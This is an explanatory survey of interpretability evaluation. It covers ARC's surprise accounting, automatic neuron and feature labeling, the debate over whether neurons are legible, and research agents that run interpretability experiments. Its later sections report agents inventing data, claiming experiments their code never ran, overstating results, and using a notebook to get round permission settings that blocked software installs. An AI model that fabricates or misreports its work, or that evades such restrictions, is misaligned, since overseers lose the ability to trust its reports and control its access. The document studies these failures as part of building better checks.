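The surprise in the explanation comes from facts about the network that could easily have been different. ARC's example is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

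| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually outputs "true" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the two halves of the network always output opposite values. One of them must therefore be true, which is enough for an OR gate to output true. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and by itself saves barely more than that, but the full explanation requires it.

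Researchers can also stop looking when an explanation's total surprise is about equal to the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. A program could in principle search for explanations with low total surprise, and ARC hopes to do this with gradient descent.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained models for testing such methods. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain a model in ARC's sense, a researcher has to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. ARC judges the estimate by surprise accounting and by comparing its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

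Random sampling is a strong baseline for estimating a model's accuracy. If a model is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 1,000 random inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. To compete with sampling, a method that reasons from the weights must be at least as accurate while using no more computation than those 1,000 runs. ARC wants such methods because sampling doesn't help with failures so rare that no sample is likely to contain one.

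ARC has studied three of the second-largest-number models in detail:

| Parameters | Length of list | Model's accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not yet competitive with sampling |

The smallest model takes two inputs, and its behavior divides into six regions, each described by a simple formula. In four regions, comparing two coefficients shows that the model is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and estimating the error rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits, which ARC considers low enough to count as full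 understanding.

The 432-parameter model has too many regions to check one at a time, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC instead looked for meaningful neurons. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9. The maximum drops to 7 only when the 9 is left out, so 9 is the largest number and 7 is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand using this idea, and it reached 99% accuracy.

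The explanation of the trained model covers only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the others have too many strong connections for the same approach. ARC also hasn't worked out how the small errors in its approximate descriptions add up. It has posed an open challenge to produce an estimate that matches sampling on this model, which it would consider a major research breakthrough.

This is a much stricter standard than researchers usually apply. Most circuit researchers would count finding neurons that track maximums as a success, and the finding is informative even though it doesn't predict the model's accuracy. But it is sobering that a model with 432 parameters has not been fully explained, since language models have millions of times as many and can easily do the same task.

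One ARC researcher has since described an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron more efficiently than sampling does. It starts with statistics such as the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how they change from layer to layer. However, this result holds on average across networks with random weights. Training adds structure, and the researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of describing such structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC plans to record structure as training creates it, because the finished weights might be impossible to decipher.

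### Someone has to state the property

Deciding what to prove can require a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though checking the proof requires none. The decision is easy for Max-of-4, because the right answer is the largest number and every list is equally likely. Gross and colleagues' approach extends to any other exactly defined measure of performance. For a language model, this might be its average prediction loss on a fixed set of texts. However, a proof that a model predicts text well wouldn't show that it is honest or harmless.

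The same problem affects estimates. ARC hopes to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model to make that probability small. This requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their consequences. The ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and notes that no concise set of rules has captured morality well. One idea is to use a person's later judgment as the standard, but the function would then have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that persuade the person that it has improved.

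Researchers could use a model as a judge to label harmful outputs instead of writing a function to do it. They might then prove an exact limit on how often the judge would label an output harmful. But if the judge missed some kinds of harm, the model being judged could still be dangerous even though the proof was valid.

A proof or estimate of average performance must also specify how likely each input is. Gross and colleagues' proofs bound accuracy on separate groups of inputs, so researchers can give some groups more weight than others, although the resulting bound may be poor if the weighting is far from uniform. Nobody can write down how likely each prompt to a chatbot is. The ARC researcher suggests learning these probabilities from samples of real prompts, because training may have shaped the model's weights to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This argument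 is less convincing for jailbreaks, which people can change after the estimate is finished.

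## Labeling features with human concepts

A proof needs an exactly defined property, but nobody can define most of a language model's features in advance. Training a sparse dictionary gives researchers a list of numbered directions. Someone then has to find out what each direction responds to and describe it in a few words, such as "text written in Portuguese". This description is the feature's *label*. People can't label millions of features by hand, so they use language models.

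The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A program runs a large sample of text through the model and saves the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. A language model, called the *explainer*, reads these passages and writes a label.
3. Another language model, the *judge*, reads the label and predicts where the feature will be active. The more often it is right, the higher the label's score.

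A script can run all of this without help, for single neurons as well as for features.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI first tried this on a large scale in 2023. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They scored the labels by *simulation*. GPT-4 read a label and a passage, but not the real activations, and guessed how active the neuron would be on each token:

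simulation score = correlation between guessed and real activations

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly as the real activations do, and 0 means there is no relationship. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4 and the guesses are 0, 0, 4 and 2, the score is 1, because correlation ignores overall scale.

Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a label that scored above 0.7, the level at which the simulator's guesses account for about half of the variation in the activations. People hired to write labels did better than GPT-4, but their labels also scored poorly, so GPT-4's weakness as an explainer only partly accounts for the low scores. Perhaps most of the neurons had no short description, or perhaps the simulator couldn't make good use of one.

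Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to give a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed scores that take less because they need only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, the judge reads the label and some whole passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature was active on those words.

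Fuzzing can catch mistakes that detection misses. Suppose a feature is active on sums of money in texts about taxes, and the explainer labels it "taxes". The label does well on detection because the activating passages are about taxes. In fuzzing, the judge would expect the word "tax" to be marked and would wrongly reject a passage where "$400" is marked.

### Ten texts and three labels

Suppose a feature is active on anything written in Portuguese. The judge reads ten texts and decides whether each one activates the feature. Five of them activate it: two recipes, a news report, a poem and a letter, all in Portuguese. The other five are in English. The detection score is the number of correct answers out of ten, and random guessing would get about five right.

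The choice of English texts matters a lot. In one version of the test, all five are about subjects unrelated to Portuguese, such as football. In a harder version, three are about Portuguese: a history of the language, a review of a phrasebook and an advertisement for lessons.

| Label | Unrelated English texts | Three English texts about Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| "Text written in Portuguese" | 10/10 | 10/10 |
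| "The Portuguese language" | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| "Recipes in Portuguese" | 7/10 | 7/10 |

The label "The Portuguese language" is too broad. In the harder test, the judge correctly accepts the five Portuguese texts and rejects the two unrelated ones, but it also accepts the three English texts about Portuguese. This mistake doesn't show up in the easier test. "Recipes in Portuguese" is too narrow and loses three points in both tests, because the judge rejects the news report, the poem and the letter. A program should report missed texts and false alarms separately, since either kind of error can produce the same score of 7 out of 10.

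Even the harder test can miss a wrong label. The label "text in a language other than English" would also get 10 out of 10, and only a text in Spanish or some other language would show that it is wrong.

### Thinking of the rival label

Someone has to think of the rival explanation before adding the Spanish text, and that takes knowledge of the world. A feature that is active on "Enter the amount from line 12" might respond to tax forms, to forms of any kind, or to instructions to copy a number. Telling these apart requires testing the feature on texts such as a customs declaration, a newspaper column about taxes and a spreadsheet tutorial. There is no complete list of what a feature might mean, whereas a program that searches for circuits can list every edge it might remove.

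Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since described harder cases in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *I Can See Everything* (2026). One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too. Another neuron tracked the feeling of being vindicated when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, a description that no small, specialized program could come up with.

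Automatic labels can also be too vague to test properly. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one feature from a dictionary for Qwen3-32B "clamping". The label could refer to carpentry, surgery or computer code that keeps a number within a range, and a judge would have to guess which. The examples on the feature's page come from about 2.1 million tokens of text, so a rare use of the feature might not appear among them.

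### A judge with the same blind spots

The scores in the table are simple arithmetic, but they depend on a general model's answers. If neither the explainer nor the judge could decode Base64, the explainer would probably describe the "pr" neuron as having no single meaning. Even if the judge were given the correct label, it would wrongly reject the encoded web addresses, which would lower the label's score.

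A wrong label can also pass if the explainer and the judge make the same mistake. For example, an explainer that fails to detect sarcasm may write "praise" for a feature that is active on sarcastic compliments. If the judge also fails to detect the sarcasm, it would accept those passages as praise and the label would pass. A judge that detected it would reject them, and the low score would reveal the error. Using a different model as the judge therefore helps only if it makes different mistakes.

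A description can also be tested by using it to write new texts that should activate the neuron, then running the model to see whether they do. This depends less on the judge, because no model has to grade the result. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. Some of the texts activated their neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is strong evidence that the descriptions captured something those neurons respond to. But the test can't show that a description is complete. The label "Recipes in Portuguese" would pass, because every recipe written from it would activate the feature.

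### What activates a feature and what it does

The label "Portuguese" could mean that a feature is active on Portuguese text, that it makes the model write Portuguese, or that the model uses it to track which language it is reading. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only whether the label predicts the feature's activation.

An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John", both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Someone who read only the label would miss the most useful fact about the neuron, even if the label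 predicted its activations well.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed labeling features by their effects on the model's output. A program can multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits and list the tokens whose logits rise most. It can also strengthen the feature while the model runs and record which tokens become more likely. An explainer then writes a label from these tokens. This takes less computation than searching a large collection of text for activating passages, and it works for features that no passage in the collection activates.

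One comparison of labels based on a feature's inputs with labels based on its outputs used *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The output-based labels described the results of steering better, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence were best at predicting both activations and effects. The function of a neuron or feature near the end of the model can be simply to predict the next word. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to some unrelated things, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The labeling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding words.

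In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels in which the OpenAI team had most confidence. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted its label, and found high error rates. They then used interchange interventions to see whether the model behaved as if the labeled concept had changed, and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect.

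That result is a good reason not to rely on those labels to control the model, but it doesn't prove they were all wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. A neuron can therefore have an accurate label and still have too little influence to change an answer alone.

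Finding out what role a feature plays in the model also requires tracing its connections. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by the role they play. They also tested descriptions causally by switching a neuron off, having a judge guess its activations from the description, and replacing the real values with the guesses. At high activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A label that passes this test carries much of the information that the rest of the model gets from the neuron, which a detection score can't establish.

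### The case that most neurons are legible

Researchers largely gave up on labeling neurons after the 2023 results. According to Cammarata, when Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Most researchers blamed superposition and turned to sparse dictionaries.

Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that this was a mistake and that people can understand most neurons directly. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. From preliminary audits of that model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%.

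He explains most of the apparent mixtures as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts detecting offshoots of its original concept as it develops during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they had nothing in common, although each step was small.

The best-known mixture is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. This label makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. HeadTopics, in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. An October 30 revision of the essay clarified that the neuron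 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, but without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the retrained model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller models covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, they should have mixed more unrelated things together. This is his most direct evidence against superposition, though it comes from an image model.

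### What the percentages count

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure three years of progress. The 1.7% is the share of GPT-2 XL neurons whose label passed a fixed simulation score, and the 90% is the estimated share of poles in a much newer model that have one main job. Mowshowitz makes this point but still considers the essay an important advance.

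A fairer comparison uses the same model. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the change of model can't account for most of the difference. Either the tools have improved enormously or the standard has become easier to meet, and probably both.

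Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures to him. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. He puts little weight on a single score because he thinks it matters more why several things share a neuron.

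The standard does matter for automatic labels, however. A judge that reads the label "iy" has no reason to accept "do it yourself", so the label has to list the offshoots, and the list can become long enough to fit almost anything. The "John" neuron raises the same problem. A password cracker and a Gospel share only a name, so the neuron has two meanings if we go by what activates it and one if we go by what it adds. Shone and Dunlap go by what a neuron adds, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. That supports Cammarata's view, but it doesn't show how many kinds of text activate the same neuron.

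Tigges and colleagues give more systematic evidence than the essay. The judge could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active, and most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are mixtures. But the 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, like the scores in the easier column of the Portuguese example, where a label that is too broad gets a perfect score.

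Their descriptions also work best for a neuron's strongest activations. They defend this focus by showing that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. But that is an average over ordinary text, and the effect on some rare behavior could be much larger.

Nanda also objects that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron labeled "pointed objects" could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one labeled "socks", and neither label would reveal this. Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as more of the network is mapped, because explaining one part limits what the neighboring parts could be doing. Nobody has yet mapped a language model completely enough to test this.

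Other critics go further. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on the causal tests of the OpenAI labels, regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. The gap between 0.01% and 90% is partly due to different standards. ARC's standard is so strict that a neuron with an obvious main function can still be far from explained, and ARC hasn't yet fully explained even its 432-parameter model.

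Practical tests avoid some of this argument about definitions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their automatic labels, their most activating passages and their effects on the output, then used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

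## Language-model agents that run interpretability experiments

An interpretability agent chooses its own evidence, whereas in the usual method of labeling features, researchers decide beforehand what evidence the language model will see. The agent proposes an explanation, designs an experiment to test it, revises the explanation based on the result, and repeats until it settles on an answer. For example, if an attention head seems to copy people's names, the agent can write a sentence about two companies and check whether the head copies company names too.

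Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of the claims by intervening on the model. But these agents have been easier to build than to evaluate, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether their explanations are right.

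### The first agents

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested an early agent of this kind in *FIND* (2023). They wrote functions on numbers and text that resembled parts of neural networks, so they knew the correct description of each one. The agent chose inputs, read the outputs and described the function in words or code, without access to the function's internals.

The agent could form hypotheses and correct them, but it tended to describe a function's overall behavior and miss local details. Suppose a function doubles every number except those between 40 and 50, for which it returns 0. An agent that tries 1, 10 and 100 would conclude that the function always doubles its input, and none of its results would give it a reason to try 45.

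The same group applied the idea to real image models in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), or MAIA. MAIA's tools find the images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and summarize the results. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, an agent with these tools can generate images of a dog on a beach and of an empty lawn to test whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass.

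MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts, both for neurons in trained models and for artificial neurons with known functions. But it sometimes accepted its first hypothesis too readily, and it depended on its image tools. For example, if MAIA requests an image of a dog on a beach to test whether a neuron responds to dogs or to grass, and the image generator adds grass, the test can't distinguish between the two. The researchers concluded that a person still had to supervise the agent to catch such mistakes.

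### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay and colleagues built an agent for language models that starts where circuit search ends. It receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a published circuit, and has to work out what each component does. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time, in rounds:

1. It reads the results of the previous round.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
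3. It requests new experiments and gives a reason for each.

The agent can see which words a head attends to, and it can run activation patching on pairs of prompts it writes. It can also use the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. Another tool lists the tokens in a prompt so that the agent can patch the right position. After the agent has described every component, Claude groups them by function without running further experiments.

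Some of the agent's experiments were sensible. To test whether an IOI head responds only to people, it wrote "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". It also tried sentences with verbs other than "gave", and one that mentioned the same person twice.

The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits: IOI in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M, Greater-Than, acronyms, questions about the colors of objects, and entity tracking. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components. GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published one. The agent's score was the share of components that the judge matched to the right group. A separate score, which didn't need a judge, measured how well the agent's groups agreed with the published ones.

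For comparison, in a "one-shot" system, Claude wrote an explanation in a single pass, using a fixed set of results from the same tools. The prompts for the patching experiments came from a random sample.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but overall they were no better than the one-shot system's. Haklay and colleagues still see the agent's ability to test and refine its ideas as an important advantage, and point out that comparing final answers doesn't measure it. That is true, but better experiments should eventually lead to better answers. Either the extra experiments didn't help, or the comparison with published answers couldn't detect the improvement.

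### Published answers that are wrong or already known

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. One head in the Pythia circuit had been labelled a "previous-token head", which should attend mainly to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might still behave as described on some kinds of prompt, but an agent that reported the inconsistency would lose points for disagreeing with the published label. In the entity-tracking circuit, both systems also found several heads that didn't consistently fit their published description.

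An agent's answer can also match the published one because the agent has read it. Claude could recite the IOI circuit from memory, and the judge showed signs of knowing it too. This was easy to overlook during the tests because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, used different terms from the original paper in most of its explanations, and still made mistakes. A model that hasn't memorized a circuit may still guess the answer. For example, Claude proposed an algorithm for entity tracking much like the published one without running any experiments.

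To find out whether Claude was using its results on IOI or just remembering the answer, the researchers corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They mixed each real result with a randomly rearranged version:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

If the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and the rearranged version gives it 0.10, Claude sees 0.35 when α is 0.5 and 0.15 when α is 0.9. The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once α rose above 0.7. Claude's accuracy would not have changed with α if it had relied only on memory, so it was using the evidence.

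Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers ran it only on IOI. The test is still a useful control for any agent, because a script can run it without being given the right answer.

### A score based on swapping heads

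Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't use published answers at all. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. For every pair of heads in a circuit, a program swaps the query and key matrices, which determine where each head attends, and measures how much the model's predictions change. It then does the same with the value and output matrices, which determine what each head carries over:

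distance between two heads = (change from first swap + change from second swap) / 2

The program measures each change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a relative of KL divergence that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It then calculates a *silhouette score* for each head:

silhouette = (distance to nearest other group − distance to own group) / larger of the two

Both are average distances to the heads in a group. If a head's average distance is 0.10 to its own group and 0.25 to the nearest other group, its silhouette is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. A negative value means that the head is more interchangeable with the heads in another group. The table shows averages over all the heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task:

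| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than the published analyses. The agent had no consistent advantage here either, so the earlier tie wasn't just a result of using published answers as the standard.

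For four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups. For the fifth, Pythia, there was almost no relationship. The published groups for that circuit may be partly wrong, because its previous-token head is doubtful, but the swap-based score could also be the problem.

The score covers only attention heads, and it evaluates the groups but not their descriptions. An agent could group all the name movers together, wrongly describe them as heads that track punctuation, and still get a perfect score. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job but fail the swap because each is adapted to the activations at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept. A program could use the score to choose the best of several groupings, but would then need a different test to evaluate its choice.

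### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reversed the labeling task. Agents received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the single feature that best represented it. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, three of which appeared at two layers. The features came from published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B-IT, with 131,072 features at each layer.

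An agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and retrieve the features most active on them, or measure particular features it had already picked. It had no access to the internet or to the texts used to score it. It could run any number of rounds before submitting one feature. The researchers compared this feature with a reference feature, which they had taken from Neuronpedia or selected themselves, and calculated three scores.

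*Rank* measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads about the concept. For each text, a program sorts the whole dictionary by activation, so that the most active feature has rank 1:

rank score = 100 × 2 × reference's average rank / (feature's average rank + reference's average rank)

A feature that ranks as high as the reference scores 100. On Portuguese, the reference had an average rank of 13 and a feature that GPT-5.6 Sol submitted had an average rank of about 643, so Sol scored 4.

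*Selectivity* measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from others that don't, including near misses such as English sentences about Portuguese grammar. It rescales AUROC so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100:

selectivity = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), or 0 if this is negative

*Steering* measures whether adding the feature's direction to the activations makes the model write about the concept, or in Portuguese if that is the concept. A model judge, GPT-4o, rates the answers from 0 to 4. The program subtracts the rating of the unmodified model or of a random direction of the same size, whichever is higher:

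steering = 100 × (rating with the feature − higher control rating) / 4, or 0 if this is negative

Ten agents attempted every task three times. The overall score is the average of the three scores:

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
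| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The differences between the best agents are too small to mean much. Kimi K3's overall score varied between runs by more than its lead over Claude Opus 5.

All the agents were good at finding selective features and much worse at finding features that steer the model. But they couldn't test steering, because their tools only reported activations. The evaluators also calibrated the steering strength for the agents' features on five prompts, partly to avoid garbled answers, while using a preset strength for the reference features. The results therefore show that a feature chosen by its activations often steers poorly, but they don't show that agents would be bad at steering experiments if they could run them.

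A high steering score doesn't guarantee a useful feature, either. On real-estate listings, two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94, compared with 39 for the reference. But the judge rated 32.5% and 52.5% of their steered answers too broken or repetitive to use, and the steering score doesn't include a penalty for this.

### Good experiments, misread results

The agents' records show how they reached their answers. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was strongly active (32.9) on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", where the activation was even higher (44.0), and on "Catalytic converter", where it was 24.5. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Claude rejected it and chose the reference feature, which had an activation of 31.0 on the windowsill sentence and almost none on the other two phrases.

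When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote an equally good test but ignored the result. It compared a Portuguese passage with its Spanish and English translations. The feature it submitted was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8), and had a steering score of 0. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a clinical symptoms feature. Its candidate had an activation of 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report. With that feature added, Gemma answered a request to introduce itself with "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

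A simple program could have caught the Portuguese mistake. The agent had already decided which texts should activate the feature and which shouldn't, so a script would only have had to compare the numbers and reject the submission. A badly designed test would have been harder to catch, because someone would first have to notice which comparison was missing.

More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 got the highest overall score after writing an average of 39 texts per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. Repeated runs also gave different answers, with all three runs choosing the same feature on only 20% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the agent. Keeping only the best of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task would have raised its steering score from 31 to 46, but identifying the best attempt requires a trustworthy steering test.

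The reference features also had flaws. Tan and colleagues checked most of them against the evaluation texts when selecting them, which partly explains their near-perfect selectivity. In the agents' experiments, the reference feature for Portuguese had an activation of 21.0 on a Portuguese passage that Sol wrote, 33.7 on an English passage about Portuguese, and 45.6 on a French passage about Brazil. It seems to respond to Portuguese-related subjects as well as to text written in Portuguese.

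Sol's own feature did not activate on that English passage and steered the model slightly better than the reference did. It still scored only 64 overall, against the reference's 95, because it was weaker and so ranked much lower. It isn't obvious that the reference is the better answer to the question Sol was asked, although a strong feature is more useful for some purposes. As with the previous-token head, an agent may have found a problem in the answer used to judge it.

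### Agents that report success too readily

People who use agents in their daily research are familiar with mistakes like GLM's. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of work with an agent called Scribe. Its main advice is to let the agent work in a notebook, which holds code, results and notes in one document and keeps a loaded model in memory between experiments. The agent can then fix an error without starting again, and a person can follow what it did.

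In one test, Goodfire gave Scribe a sparse dictionary for Evo 2, a model of DNA, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins. The paper that introduced Evo 2 had already reported this feature, so the finding is easy to confirm. But if the agent's underlying model was trained on that paper, the finding could have the same weakness as the IOI results.

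Goodfire mainly complains that agents are too optimistic. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent the data and plot the trend it expected. Others described a mediocre score as a "meaningful signal", or wrote up the one input in a hundred that worked. Some mistook an obvious bug for a breakthrough and reported 100% accuracy without suspicion. An agent can run tests to find out whether it has finished an ordinary programming task, but in research it has to judge when a result is too good to be true and when to accept that an idea has failed.

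Goodfire has a second model review the agent's work, either while the experiment is running or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams, since copies of one model are likely to share mistakes.

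The notebook also created a security problem. When permission settings stopped agents from installing software through the command line, the agents found that they could run the same command from the notebook. Nothing suggests that this caused harm, but it shows why restrictions have to cover every tool that can run code.

### Checking research by running it again

A reviewer who reads only an agent's report can't tell whether the agent did what it claims. Chenhao Tan describes agents that reported ablation studies although their code contained none. Another agent "validated" its circuit by checking that each component was on the list it had started from, without testing the circuit.

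Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system called MechEvalAgent to catch such problems. Tan is one of the coauthors, and the system uses Claude Code with Goodfire's notebook tool. Separate agents fill in a yes-or-no checklist about three qualities of a project:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
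- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a new agent gets the same results from the plan and code without seeing the original report.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for at least one new model and one new example, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

The researchers tried it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent had repeated a known study, such as the one on the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. Human researchers had published the other ten. Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists, with one of them assessing each project.

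In the IOI project, the agent concluded that its results "strongly supported" its hypothesis, although its circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. In a project on acronyms, rerunning the experiment gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human rater had missed this. None of the 20 agent projects passed the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty, compared with 60% of the human projects.

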